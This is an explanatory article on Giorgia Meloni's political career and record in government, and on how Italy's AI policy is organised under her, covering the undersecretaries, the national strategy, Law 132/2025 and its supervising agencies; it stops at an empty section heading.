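# Giorgia Meloni: her political career and how AI policy is run in her government

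## How did Meloni rise from youth politics to lead her own party?

Giorgia Meloni, who is from Rome, has been Prime Minister of Italy since October 2022 and is the first woman to hold the office. She leads Brothers of Italy (Fratelli d'Italia, FdI), which she co-founded in 2012 and which commentators place anywhere from the conservative right to the far right. She joined a youth movement at 15, led a national student organisation at 19, and entered Parliament at 29 and the cabinet at 31, all within parties that no longer exist.

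Before leading her own party, Meloni belonged to three others in turn. The first was the Italian Social Movement (MSI), founded in 1946 by followers of Italian fascism. Historians call it neo-fascist because it carried on the fascist tradition after the war. The MSI dissolved in 1995, and National Alliance (AN) became its legal successor. AN is usually called post-fascist because it had fascist roots but its programme had moved away from fascism towards national conservatism. In 2009 AN merged with Forza Italia, the party of the media businessman Silvio Berlusconi, to form The People of Freedom (PdL).

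Italy's prime minister is formally called the President of the Council of Ministers, which is the cabinet. The prime minister's own administration, the Presidency of the Council, is based at Palazzo Chigi in Rome. Some cabinet members, called ministers without portfolio, head no ministry. They work through a department of the Presidency and have only the powers over a policy area that the prime minister formally hands to them (delegated authority). Meloni's only cabinet post before she became prime minister was of this kind.

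### From the Youth Front to Parliament

Meloni joined the Youth Front, the youth wing of the MSI, in 1992. She traces her start in politics to that summer's bombing in Via D'Amelio, Palermo, which killed the anti-mafia judge Paolo Borsellino. In *CV Giorgia Meloni* (Ministero dell'Interno, 2022), which the interior ministry holds from her candidacy that year, she says she wanted to help redeem Italy after the murder. She doesn't mention the Youth Front or the MSI there. The first post she lists is with Gli Antenati ("The Ancestors"), her own student network, which joined the protests against a school reform of the time.

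In 1996 she became national head of Student Action, AN's student movement, and its representative on the national forum of student associations. Two years later, at 21, she won a seat for AN on the council of the province of Rome and held it until 2002. From February 2001 she also sat on the committee that ran Youth Action, the party's youth wing. Youth Action's congress in Viterbo elected her president in 2004, making her the first woman to lead it.

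In the 2006 general election she won a seat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on AN's list in Lazio. At 29 she became its youngest-ever vice-president. She was then a loyal ally of Berlusconi. When asked about laws from his previous government that had benefited his companies, she said he had made them for himself but that they were "perfectly fair".

### Minister of Youth, 2008–2011

The centre-right won the April 2008 election, and on 8 May Meloni joined Berlusconi's cabinet as Minister of Youth. She held the post until the government fell on 16 November 2011.

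The Presidency of the Council of Ministers' official biography of Meloni calls her the youngest minister in the history of the Republic. Elsewhere she is described as the second-youngest minister since 1861. Both claims can be right if the one younger minister served while Italy was a kingdom, from 1861 until 1946. The claim about the Republic is safer to repeat because it is narrower.

As youth minister, Meloni had limited powers. On 16 July 2008, ten weeks after taking office, she told the Chamber's social affairs committee that her tools and funds could not fully cover a subject that touched almost every other ministry. She would have to "knock on every door", according to the verbatim record, the Camera dei Deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (2008). Unlike her predecessor, she had no authority over sport. When a deputy complained about restricted entry to university courses, she could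 offer an opinion and promise to raise it with the education minister. She was discussing road deaths after nights out with the undersecretary responsible for drugs policy.

She did have some powers and funds of her own. She could draft bills for the cabinet, and hoped her first would be on publicly run meeting places for young people. When the government assigned delegated powers, it had given her several funds from the ministries for labour and social solidarity. The night before the hearing, two Chamber committees had approved an amendment she wanted, putting €24 million over three years into a guarantee for young couples' home loans. Livia Turco, an opposition deputy who had once been responsible for youth policy herself, was sympathetic but doubtful. She said youth policy needed someone with direct authority, and that a minister without it risked having no influence.

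Meloni also changed the ministry's name from "youth policies" to "youth" (*gioventù*), and Daniela Sbrollini of the Democratic Party suspected an ideological motive. Meloni answered that "youth policies" sounded sectional and a little like welfare, that *gioventù* was the common term in Europe, and that both the Youth Front and the Communist youth had used the word.

In August 2008, a month after the hearing, Meloni called on Italian athletes to boycott the opening ceremony of the Beijing Olympics in protest at China's treatment of Tibet. The matter was outside her brief, and she had no power to stop athletes from attending. The government did not share her position, and both Berlusconi and the foreign minister, Franco Frattini, criticised her.

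#### The "Right to the Future" package

In November 2010 Meloni launched her largest initiative, a package of five measures. The Ministero della Gioventù's slides for it, *Diritto al futuro*, are subtitled "Bamboccioni a chi?", roughly "Who are you calling big babies?", a retort to the cliché that young Italians will not leave their parents' home. Meloni allocated €216 million, and other public bodies and private firms brought the total to €300 million.

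| Measure | Money | How it worked | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs for young parents | €51 million | €5,000 to an employer who gave a permanent contract to a parent under 35 without steady work | 10,000 jobs |
| Home loans | €50 million | State guarantee on mortgages of up to €200,000 for couples under 35 with low incomes and insecure contracts | 10,000 couples |
| Talent and enterprise | €100 million, of which €60 million private | The state paid 40% of schemes that companies and foundations set up for people under 35 | No headcount |
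| Student loans | €19 million | State guarantee on loans of up to €25,000, with repayment over 3 to 15 years | 30,000 students |
| Recruitment campuses | €11.5 million | Residential courses where graduates met employers | 20,000 graduates |

These five add up to €231.5 million. The remaining €68.5 million, nearly a quarter of the headline figure, was spending she shared with regions, provinces and municipalities through agreements on things like youth information centres, hostels and road safety.

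The €50 million for home loans was still a lot for her department. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2010) budgeted about €32.9 million for the ordinary youth policy fund in 2011, after a cut by Parliament. Meloni (2013) later recalled finding the money for the loans despite the department's meagre resources.

Getting the money to young people took longer than she had planned. At the launch, the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that everything was due to be running by January 2011. The site later reported her announcement that the jobs, home-loan and student-loan funds, worth €120 million together, were "finally" in operation. She made it on 31 August, eleven weeks before she left office.

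The student loan fund took time to set up because each step needed another institution's agreement. Parliament had created the legal basis for the fund in 2007, before Meloni was a minister, but she still had to set its rules jointly with the economy minister, which they did in a decree of 19 November 2010. She signed an agreement with the banks' association on 18 May 2011, and a contract with Consap, the state-owned company that manages public guarantee funds, followed on 23 June. The preamble to a recent decree on the same fund sets out this sequence (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2025). Even after the contract was signed, each bank could decide whether to lend.

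#### What became of the measures

In the first official account of the measures, Andrea Riccardi, who took over youth policy in the next government, told the same Chamber committee on 31 May 2012 that all of them were in operation and largely carried out. But the Camera dei Deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (2012) shows that he repeated each fund's budget and targets without saying how many people had been hired or how many mortgages granted. He reported that the social security institute had the €51 million for the jobs scheme and had opened a register of young parents looking for work. The campuses had been piloted in 2009, before the package, and by the ministry's own count 77% of the 600 graduates in the pilot had a job offer within the year.

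His account looks far too generous about the home-loan fund. Its terms were strict: banks could ask for no security beyond the mortgage on the home and had to keep their interest rates under a ceiling. In a statement published by Fratelli d'Italia (2013) on 3 July 2013, Meloni complained that the fund was underused and demanded an explanation. Cécile Kyenge, answering for the government of the day, blamed the banks' distrust of the terms, and Meloni said Riccardi had done the same. Marco Marsilio, a deputy from Meloni's party, claimed in a speech on Fratelli d'Italia's website that the banks had paid out less than €1 million of the €50 million. He had a motive to blame the banks and the government, but little motive to make a scheme by one of his party's founders look unused.

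As a remedy, Kyenge wanted to loosen the terms and extend the guarantee to borrowers whom banks considered safer. Meloni called that a disguised gift to the banks. She proposed instead that the state deny a separate guarantee on bank liabilities to any bank that stayed out of the fund.

Meloni's fund closed on 29 September 2014 with about €49.2 million left, according to Consap's *Relazione sull'attività svolta dal Fondo di garanzia per la prima casa* (2025). A guarantee costs money only when a borrower defaults, so the leftover sum does not by itself show how few mortgages there were. Following its own approach, the government replaced the fund with a much larger one with wider eligibility, and by the end of 2024 banks had granted 464,371 mortgages under the new scheme, worth some €54 billion. The looser terms clearly persuaded banks to take part, but Meloni's objection also had some merit.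 People under 35 on insecure contracts, the group she had designed her fund for, account for just 2,258 of those mortgages, or about 0.5%, while 55% went to borrowers with no priority claim. The 2,258 figure understates the group somewhat, because in 2021 the government folded it into a general category for everyone under 36.

The student-loan fund survived but was little used. Gadda (2025), in *Università*, an article for the business supplement of *Corriere della Sera*, counted just over 2,500 loans in almost 14 years, or about 182 a year. Meloni had hoped it would reach 30,000 students. Gadda attributed the low uptake partly to thin public funding and a cumbersome procedure, and partly to Italian habits, since only about 1% of students in Italy borrow for their studies, compared with 12% in Germany. Meloni's government has since relaunched the scheme. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Study Fund is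 relaunching as a fully digital service* reports that students can borrow up to €50,000, or €70,000 for a course abroad, with a 70% public guarantee.

### The break with The People of Freedom

Meloni kept her base in the youth movement while she was a minister. When AN merged into the PdL in 2009, the two parties' youth wings merged too, and she became president of the new organisation, Young Italy. She gave up the post in June 2012, calling it a necessary step for generational change.

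Berlusconi resigned in November 2011 during a financial crisis, and his party, the PdL, then supported the government of his successor, the economist Mario Monti. Meloni opposed that support. In November 2012 she announced that she would run against Angelino Alfano in primaries for the PdL leadership, but the party cancelled them. She then joined two other PdL politicians, Ignazio La Russa and Guido Crosetto, in a campaign against Monti's policies and for a renewal of the party. By then they were also openly critical of Berlusconi's leadership.

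Within weeks the three left and, on 21 December 2012, founded Brothers of Italy, named after the first words of the national anthem. Several leaders of Young Italy went with them, including Carlo Fidanza and Marco Perissa, who had succeeded Meloni as its president. The new party therefore started with a core of people who had risen through the organisation she had run for three years. It was also a legal successor to AN, which gave former AN members unhappy in the PdL an alternative.

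Despite the break with Berlusconi, FdI stood in his centre-right coalition at the general election of early 2013, and won 2.0% of the vote and nine seats. Meloni was re-elected in Lombardy and became leader of the party's deputies on 3 April.

A year later, on 8 March 2014, the party's congress in Fiuggi elected Meloni national president to succeed La Russa, after a primary among its supporters. By then the party had added "National Alliance" to its name. In the European Parliament election that spring, she headed its list in all five Italian constituencies and received 348,700 personal votes, but FdI won no seats because its 3.7% of the vote was below the 4% threshold.

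## How did she become prime minister, and how has she stayed in office?

FdI missed the 4% threshold in the 2014 European election, but by 2022 it was the largest party in Italy. It grew mainly by taking votes from its allies. The centre-right coalition as a whole won about as many votes in 2022, when it took power, as in 2018, when it fell short of a majority.

### From 4% to first place

Meloni achieved her first big personal result when she ran for mayor of Rome in June 2016. Berlusconi, who had by then revived Forza Italia, backed a different candidate. Matteo Salvini, leader of the League, a right-wing party with northern roots, supported Meloni. She won 20.6% of the vote, almost twice the share of Berlusconi's candidate, but did not reach the run-off.

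Meloni had beaten Berlusconi's candidate in her home city, but this did little for her party elsewhere. In the general election of March 2018, FdI won 4.4% of the vote and 32 of the 630 seats in the Chamber. Voters on the right who wanted a change from Berlusconi mostly chose the League.

Three governments followed in that parliament, and FdI stayed out of all of them. The first was a coalition of the League and the populist Five Star Movement, and the second was a coalition of Five Star and the centre-left Democratic Party. In February 2021 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, formed the third, a government of national unity. FdI was the only major party that refused to join it.

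Meloni became widely known outside politics during the second of these governments. At a rally in Rome on 19 October 2019, she attacked a proposal to put "parent 1" and "parent 2" on children's identity cards, and ended with the words "I am Giorgia. I'm a woman, I'm a mother, I'm Italian, I'm Christian." Two Milanese DJs turned the speech into a satirical dance track, which drew millions of views. In her autobiography she says it changed her "from a boring politician into a curious pop phenomenon".

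The polls suggest the speech helped less than this story implies. FdI had already won 6.4% in the European election that May and was polling at roughly 7–8% just before the rally. It was at about 10% by the end of the year and 16–17% when Draghi took office. More than half of its rise from 4.4% to 26% therefore came before she decided to oppose him.

That decision probably still mattered a good deal. The League and Forza Italia both joined Draghi's government, so right-wing voters who disliked it or its COVID-19 rules had only one large party to turn to. FdI overtook the League in the polls in mid-2021. But the League had been losing support since August 2019, when Salvini brought down the government he was part of, and polls alone cannot separate the two causes.

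| Share of the vote, Chamber of Deputies | 2018 | 2022 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brothers of Italy | 4.4% | 26.0% | +21.6 |
| League | 17.4% | 8.8% | −8.6 |
| Forza Italia | 14.0% | 8.1% | −5.9 |
| Smaller centrist ally | 1.3% | 0.9% | −0.4 |
| Whole coalition | 37.0% | 43.8% | +6.8 |

The coalition's 6.8-point gain in vote share came more from lower turnout than from new supporters. The coalition received about 12.2 million votes in 2018 and 12.3 million in 2022, while turnout fell by nine points.

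### The ECR Party

In 2020 Meloni also became president of the European Conservatives and Reformists Party (ECR Party), a federation of national conservative parties from across Europe. Some biographies give the date as 1 April, but the press reported her election in late September.

The party is easy to confuse with a group in the European Parliament that has almost the same name. The group consists of members who sit together and share out committee posts and speaking time, and it has its own leaders. Meloni did not sit in the parliament, so she could lead the party but not the group.

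The presidency gave her regular contact with foreign conservatives and a respectable answer to questions about her party's origins, but no power over European law. During the 2022 campaign she said that, as president of the European party, she shared the values of the British Conservatives, Israel's Likud and the US Republicans. She kept the post for more than two years as prime minister, until Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister of Poland, succeeded her on 14 January 2025.

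### The 2022 election

Draghi's government fell in July 2022. The Five Star Movement refused to support it in a confidence vote, and Draghi offered to resign, but President Sergio Mattarella declined. A week later the League and Forza Italia withheld their votes as well. Draghi resigned for good, and Mattarella called an early election for 25 September.

The centre-right parties then agreed that whichever of them won the most votes would propose the prime minister. The agreement had no legal force, since the president of the Republic appoints the prime minister, but it settled how the coalition would choose its candidate. FdI already led its allies in the polls.

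The coalition won 43.8% of the vote for the Chamber and 237 of its 400 seats, along with 115 of the 200 elected seats in the Senate. FdI won 119 of the Chamber seats, half of the coalition's total. Turnout was 63.9%, a record low.

The coalition's majority was this large because its opponents were divided. About a third of the seats went to whichever candidate came first in a single constituency. The centre-left, the Five Star Movement and a centrist alliance won 49.3% of the vote between them, more than Meloni's coalition, but they ran against each other.

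Berlusconi did not accept his junior role easily. On 13 October he refused to support La Russa, who had co-founded FdI with Meloni, for president of the Senate, and La Russa won only with votes from the opposition. In his notes in the chamber, Berlusconi described Meloni as "patronising, overbearing, arrogant". The parties still agreed on a cabinet within days. Meloni took office on 22 October, and her government won confidence votes in both houses within a week.

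### Far right, post-fascist or conservative?

People have argued since the election about which political label fits Meloni. "Post-fascist" is the easiest to defend because it describes her party's origins. Brothers of Italy (FdI) descends from the Italian Social Movement (MSI) through National Alliance (AN), and its logo still includes the MSI's tricolour flame.

People who call Meloni far right also point to her positions and allies. While running for mayor in 2016, she promised to name a street after Giorgio Almirante, the MSI's long-time leader, which angered Rome's Jewish community. In 2021 she signed the Madrid Charter, a text by the Spanish far-right party Vox that accuses left-wing groups in Latin America of a "criminal project". At a Vox event she spoke against the "LGBT lobby", mass migration and "the bureaucrats of Brussels". In 2022 she campaigned for a naval blockade against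 illegal immigration. Some academics described her government as the most right-wing in Italy since 1945.

Meloni calls herself a conservative, and in 2022 she told the foreign press that fascism belonged to history. Gianfranco Fini, who led both the MSI and AN, called her an anti-fascist, a label she also rejects as political. Her conduct in office is better evidence of her politics than either statement. *Italy weighs the results as Giorgia Meloni's government sets a longevity record* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes her as governing largely pragmatically, supporting Ukraine and working within the European institutions.

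News agencies still disagree about how to label Meloni's politics. *Meloni government becomes Italy's longest-lasting*, an AFP report published by Hürriyet Daily News, calls FdI far-right. Reuters' *Italy's Meloni says she aims to remain in office until end of term* (2026) calls her coalition conservative and uses "far-right" for a newer party that competes with it.

"Conservative" describes her foreign and budget policy well, but it fits less well on migration and the family, where she has changed her positions less. In October 2024, for example, the Senate voted 84 to 58 to extend Italy's ban on surrogacy to couples who go abroad for it.

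### What her government has done

#### Ukraine and the EU

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Meloni wanted better relations with Moscow. She condemned the invasion, promised to keep sending arms to Ukraine, and has supported the country throughout her time in office. This reassured allies who worried about Berlusconi's and Salvini's ties to Russia.

She has worked with the EU's institutions but still quarrels with them. In August 2024 she called it "surrealist" that the European Commission was taking Italy to court over welfare rules that favoured Italians over recent immigrants. According to ABC News, her relationship with US President Donald Trump was a diplomatic asset, at least at first.

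#### Public finances

Financial markets were also uneasy about Meloni in 2022. Her government continued Draghi's subsidies against high energy prices, but has otherwise kept a tight budget and cut back some costly measures. Her critics mostly accept that she has controlled the deficit, but complain that she has done little else for the economy.

#### Migration and public order

Meloni never carried out the naval blockade. In February 2023 a migrant boat sank off Calabria, killing at least 86 people, and opposition parties called for her interior minister to resign. That November she agreed with Albania to hold migrants in centres there while Italy processed their claims, but judges in Rome refused to approve the first detentions in 2024. Her supporters credit her with a sharp fall in arrivals.

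She has acted faster on public order. One of her first decrees set prison terms of up to six years for illegal raves, and its wording was broad enough to cover other gatherings. Another decree, in 2023, toughened penalties for young offenders. The number of minors in prison has since risen by 50%, according to the prisoners' rights group Antigone, cited in The Straits Times' *Italy's Meloni has a youth problem as election approaches* (2026).

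#### The referendum on the judiciary

Meloni's largest defeat was over the courts. In Italy, judges and public prosecutors belong to the same profession and answer to the same governing council. Her government wanted to change the constitution to separate their careers and give each group its own council. The plan would also have chosen council members by lot instead of by election and created a new court to handle discipline.

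Supporters said that judges would be more impartial if prosecutors were no longer their colleagues, and that drawing lots would weaken the factions in the council. Critics feared that prosecutors would come under the government's influence. Supporters replied that the text still guaranteed prosecutors' independence.

Parliament approved the reform in October 2025, but without the two-thirds majority that would have ruled out a referendum. On 22 and 23 March 2026, voters rejected it by 53.2% to 46.8%, on a turnout of 55.7%. The Straits Times reports 54% against and a turnout of 59%, probably because its figures leave out Italians abroad.

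Turnout was unusually high among young people. About 67% of under-35s voted, and 60% of those voted No. But under-35s make up only about a fifth of the electorate, so these figures imply that older voters also rejected the reform, though by a smaller margin.

Meloni stayed in office. In 2016, she had campaigned for the No side in a referendum on a different constitutional reform, and demanded early elections when Prime Minister Matteo Renzi lost. Renzi resigned the next day.

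### The longevity record

In early September 2026 Meloni's government became the longest-lasting in the history of the Italian Republic, at 1,413 days. The previous record was 1,412 days, set by Berlusconi's government of 2001–2005. ABC News dates the new record to Thursday 3 September, while Xinhua's *Meloni government becomes Italy's longest-serving since establishment of republic* (2026) dates it to Friday 4 September. The dates differ because only the earlier one counts the day she took office. Friday is the better date because the figure for Berlusconi's government also leaves out its first day.

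The record is for how long a single government has lasted, not for total time as prime minister. Berlusconi spent about nine years in office across four governments. When his record-setting government resigned in 2005, he immediately formed a new one. Meloni would have to win again and serve most of a second term to match his total.

Meloni's government has lasted unusually long for Italy, which has had 68 governments since 1946. They have lasted about 14 months on average, and none has completed a five-year term without interruption. Analysts cited by Xinhua credit her government's survival to the unity of her coalition and the divisions among her opponents. The coalition has stayed united partly because the League and Forza Italia each won less than 9% of the vote in 2022, so neither could expect to lead a government if it brought hers down.

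Her supporters say stability has brought results, citing more than a million additional jobs and unemployment below 6%. FdI claims 1.3 million more permanent jobs, citing the national statistics institute. Both job figures can be right, since permanent jobs can grow faster than total employment when employers convert temporary contracts. Neither figure shows how much of the growth her policies caused.

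Critics say she has used her time in office poorly. Lorenzo Pregliasco, head of the polling firm Youtrend, calls the government stable but says it "hasn't achieved much in terms of structural reforms", in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Productivity remains weak, the population is ageing, and health care and schools have long-standing problems. Giuseppe Conte, leader of the Five Star Movement, attacks her over the cost of living.

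The critics' case is strongest on young people. A Reuters article in The Straits Times reports that the share of 15- to 24-year-olds who have a job is the lowest in the euro area, and that a young graduate in Germany earns on average 80% more than one in Italy. Supporters say youth unemployment is at a record low, but that rate counts only people who are looking for work. In the same article, Lorenzo De Sio, a political scientist at Luiss University in Rome, says Meloni has made "no significant economic reforms". In Youtrend's polling, 35% of all voters approved of the government, but only 25% of those under 35 did.

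### The 2027 election

The next general election is due by the end of 2027, and polls from around the start of December put Meloni's coalition level with the centre-left or slightly behind. On 5 December, *Sondaggi politici, campo largo al 44,6%* (Briotti, 2026) reported a poll with the centre-left at 44.6% and the four governing parties at a combined 41.8%. *Cosa dicono gli ultimi sondaggi politici?* (Limoncelli, 2026) reported an SWG poll from 30 November in which the centre-left led by just over two points. A third poll, in Libero Quotidiano's *Sondaggio Lab21, campo largo e centrodestra* (2026), had the two sides neck and neck.

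FdI is still above its 2022 result, at 27.5% to 28.1% in the first two polls, but the League has fallen from 8.8% to 5.8% in Briotti's figures, and a new rival has appeared to the coalition's right. Roberto Vannacci, a former general who entered the European Parliament on the League's list in 2024, founded National Future in February 2026. The party reached 8.8% in polls in late September, according to Skai.gr's *Ιταλία* (2026), but had fallen to 6.5% by December.

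A few points could matter a lot under the new electoral law, which Meloni's coalition pushed through Parliament. In July the Chamber unexpectedly rejected a government amendment linked to the law after some members of her coalition defected. She then warned her allies that defeat could cause a government crisis, and on 8 October the Chamber passed the law by 227 votes to 164 (Zampano, 2026, *Italy’s parliament gives final approval to Meloni’s electoral reform*).

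The law abolishes the single-member constituencies that helped Meloni in 2022. Parties now win seats in proportion to their votes, and the leading coalition gets a bonus if it wins at least 42% of the vote in both houses. If it falls short in either house, all seats are shared out proportionally, according to Xinhua's *Italian parliament's lower house approves new election law* (2026). The bonus in the Chamber is 70 seats, according to the election tracker Capivote's *Itália 2027*.

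The law would help Meloni's opponents if the election matched the 5 December figures. The centre-left would pass 42% and her coalition would just miss it. She would have about 48% with Vannacci's voters, but an alliance with National Future would make it harder for her to present herself as a moderate conservative and could lose her votes in the centre.

The centre-left's 44.6% is the combined score of seven parties, which must agree on a programme and a candidate for prime minister before the election to qualify for the bonus. They have not yet chosen a candidate, and relations between the two largest, the Democratic Party and the Five Star Movement, are tense.

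The date of the next election is also undecided. Parliament's term ends on 13 October 2027, and the vote must follow within 70 days. On 16 September 2026 Meloni said she wanted to serve the full term. Three weeks later Lucio Malan, who leads FdI in the Senate, suggested voting in May alongside local elections, then backed away, according to Sky TG24's *Possibili elezioni anticipate a maggio?* (2026). The opposition plans to challenge the electoral law in the Constitutional Court, which has struck down parts of earlier electoral laws, so the rules could change again before the election.

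## Who is responsible for AI policy in her government?

Alessio Butti of FdI, an undersecretary in the Presidency of the Council, is responsible for AI policy in Meloni's government. Alfredo Mantovano, another undersecretary there, is responsible for security, including the agency that enforces the rules on AI systems. No minister is in charge of AI, whereas Meloni's predecessor, Mario Draghi, had a minister for innovation, Vittorio Colao.

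Butti is not a member of the cabinet and cannot submit bills to it. This limits his influence and gives Meloni more direct control over the main decisions. She and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented the bill that became Italy's AI law, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

### Alessio Butti and his department

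Butti has only the powers that Meloni delegates to him, and she has delegated them in stages. In November 2022 she put him in charge of strategy for ultra-fast broadband, as Pollina and Fonte reported for Reuters. The state lender, Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), was then considering an offer for Telecom Italia's landline network under a plan that Draghi had championed. Butti had criticised the plan and wanted CDP to take control of the whole company.

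A year later Butti's authority also covered AI. The Italian Government described the task as defining its "strategic guidelines and coordination activities". He can propose a direction and bring ministries together, but they keep their own powers. Under the decrees of 2026, for example, the minister for public administration sets priorities for training state employees in AI, and the interior ministry is responsible for the data when police use facial recognition. Decode39, an Italian news site, overstated Butti's authority when it called him the member of the government "in charge of all things digital".

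Butti works through the Department for Digital Transformation, an office of the Presidency with its own civil servants. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Legislative decrees*, the department drew up the plan for supervising AI that the government later adopted. The department also prepares the national AI strategy.

Ministers discuss digital policy together in the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transition. Meloni chaired its meeting at Palazzo Chigi on 9 November 2023, where AI was a main subject. The Italian Government's *Meeting of the Interministerial Committee for Digital Transition* (2023) lists six ministers as present, including Deputy Prime Minister Antonio Tajani, who joined by video link. Butti and Mantovano also attended, as did representatives of the regions, provinces and municipalities. Italy's AI law has since given the committee the formal power to approve the national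 AI strategy, which Butti's department writes. The committee must do this at least every two years.

### Alfredo Mantovano and the security brief

Mantovano, a magistrate who once sat in Parliament for AN, is one of Meloni's closest aides. He is secretary to the cabinet, so unlike Butti he attends its meetings. Meloni has also delegated to him her authority over the intelligence services and cybersecurity.

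His role in AI policy comes mostly from the second of these. Two state agencies supervise AI in Italy. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which works on digitising public administration, falls within Butti's area. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) falls within Mantovano's and is the one of the two that can inspect and fine companies.

Mantovano also speaks for the government on AI. On 10 June 2026 he and the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, presented two AI decrees to the press. Sky TG24's *Governo Meloni, ok del Cdm a decreti sull’IA* (2026) quotes him as saying that Italy was the first nation with a comprehensive national law on AI. That is true within the EU, but South Korea's parliament had passed a general AI law in December 2024, nine months before Italy's. Mantovano added that the decrees put the person at the centre, in line with Pope Leo XIV's latest encyclical, which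 is about AI.

### The Amato affair

In October 2023 Alberto Barachini of Forza Italia, a third undersecretary in the Presidency, caused Meloni some embarrassment over AI. Barachini, who is responsible for publishing and information, had set up a commission to study how algorithms would affect journalism and publishing. Its chairman was Giuliano Amato, who was 85 and had twice been prime minister, in governments that Meloni's side opposed.

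Fox News, relying on The Telegraph, reported that Meloni had not been told about the choice of Amato and let it be known that she was "irritated". Emma Pavanelli, an opposition deputy, called the choice a sign of "dinosaur-ocracy", and the newspaper La Stampa questioned whether Amato knew what an algorithm was. An undersecretary blamed a "communication mix-up" and apologised to Meloni. Fox News describes this person as the undersecretary for innovation, which is Butti's title, but the commission was part of Barachini's brief. The article also wrongly places Forza Italia in the opposition.

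In January 2024, Meloni told a press conference that the commission had not been her initiative, and Amato resigned. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches at the Gregorian University in Rome and has advised the Vatican on AI, replaced him.

Meloni had less control over AI policy at that point than the organisation of her office suggests. A junior coalition partner started an AI commission inside her administration without her knowledge, while Butti was appointing a separate committee to write the national strategy. But she did not need formal power to get her way. The commission's chairman left after she publicly distanced herself from it.

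### The national strategy and the €1 billion fund

Butti's committee produced the Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024–2026, which the government published in full in July 2024. It sets goals and proposes projects in scientific research, public administration, business and training, but it is not binding.

The best-known promise of these years is a €1 billion public investment fund, which the government has described in quite different ways. Decode39 reported that in autumn 2023 Butti announced an AI fund for small and medium-sized firms, with CDP and ACN as partners, that was due to reach €800 million. By 2024 the figure was €1 billion, and Butti spoke of the money as already invested. *Butti*, Alfieri's article for Il Sole 24 Ore, quotes him as saying, "We came up with a bill and invested 1 billion in public funds", although Parliament had not yet passed the bill.

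Article 23 of the law that Parliament passed in September 2025 allows the government to direct up to €1 billion from an existing venture capital fund towards AI and related technologies. CDP Venture Capital manages the investments. By June 2026 it had allocated €313 million to AI, according to the cabinet's communiqué, Consiglio dei Ministri (2026).

That money supports more than 150 start-ups and about 20 funds run by other managers. Companies may have received less than €313 million so far, because those managers still have to choose where to invest their allocations. The government expects more than €500 million in new investments over the next three years. Even if all of that comes from the same source, the total would be about €813 million by 2029.

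The government can also help AI projects without paying for them. On 4 August 2026 the cabinet declared two data-centre programmes, worth a combined total of about €6.8 billion, to be of strategic national interest, which lets them use a faster permit process. *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026), a summary by the builders' association ANCE, lists them as a campus of up to 400 megawatts near Milan and a much smaller site at a former coal mine in Sardinia.

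#### The committee updating the strategy

The current strategy runs out at the end of 2026. On 18 June a new committee of 13 members began work on an update, with Butti present. Gianluigi Greco, rector of the University of Calabria, coordinates the committee, as he did the one for the current strategy. Its members include Benanti, the president of the National Research Council and several professors. Four members come from the Presidency and the ministries for enterprise, universities and defence.

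Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* lists no member from a technology company, a trade union or a consumer group, although the committee can hold hearings with companies and unions. Members work unpaid and have signed a confidentiality agreement. Their mandate lasts until 31 January 2027, and the government can extend it.

### Who supervises AI under Law 132/2025

Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, complements the EU AI Act, which sets binding rules for AI systems according to their risk. The Senate first approved the bill on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber amended it on 25 June. The Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official gazette, published the final text as *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) on 25 September, and the law took effect on 10 October.

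The EU AI Act requires each country to name at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority decides which outside bodies may check high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority deals with systems that are already on sale or in use. Butti had considered creating a foundation to regulate AI, but the government chose two existing agencies and left other regulators in charge of their own sectors.

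| Body | Role in AI |
|---|---|
| AgID | Notifying authority. Promotes AI, and accredits and monitors the bodies that check systems |
| ACN | Main market surveillance authority. Inspects, imposes fines and acts as Italy's contact point for the EU |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB (markets), IVASS (insurance) | High-risk systems that financial firms use directly in providing financial services |
| Garante (data protection) | High-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, plus its existing powers over personal data |
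| AGCOM (communications) | Keeps its existing powers over online platforms |

Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* describes how responsibilities are divided between the two agencies and the financial regulators. A coordination committee in the Presidency brings together the directors general of AgID and ACN and the head of Butti's department. The authorities send the Presidency a yearly report through this committee, partly to help the government decide whether to change the rules.

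#### The objection about independence

Critics object that AgID and ACN both answer to the government. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, raises this problem, and the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The government is a large user of AI, and if a ministry broke the rules, ACN might have to investigate colleagues of the person who appointed its head.

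The government does not answer this objection directly in its communiqué on the decrees. It argues that the Italian rules comply fully with the EU AI Act and take account of everything the European Commission raised in regular talks. It also points to the role of the other regulators. The second argument is stronger, because the Garante is independent of the government and covers police and border systems, where abuse could do the most harm. But ACN still supervises AI in much of the rest of the public sector, such as a system that helps decide welfare claims.

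Cost was probably another reason to choose the existing agencies. The Italian Government's *Bozza D.lgs. IA autorita formazione lavoro Relazione tecnica* (2026), a draft technical report, states that the new arrangements bring no extra cost to public finances, so AgID has to take on its new work with the resources it already has.

### The two decrees of 2026

Law 132/2025 left many details to legislative decrees, which the government adopts with the force of law under powers granted by Parliament. The cabinet gave two of them preliminary approval on 10 June 2026. After Parliament and the regulators had commented, it gave final approval on 4 August.

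The first decree, on supervision and training, became Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 and took effect on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026). It is less clear whether the second, on police use and liability, is in force. The cabinet has completed its work on it, but it takes effect only after publication in the official gazette.

#### Supervision, training and work

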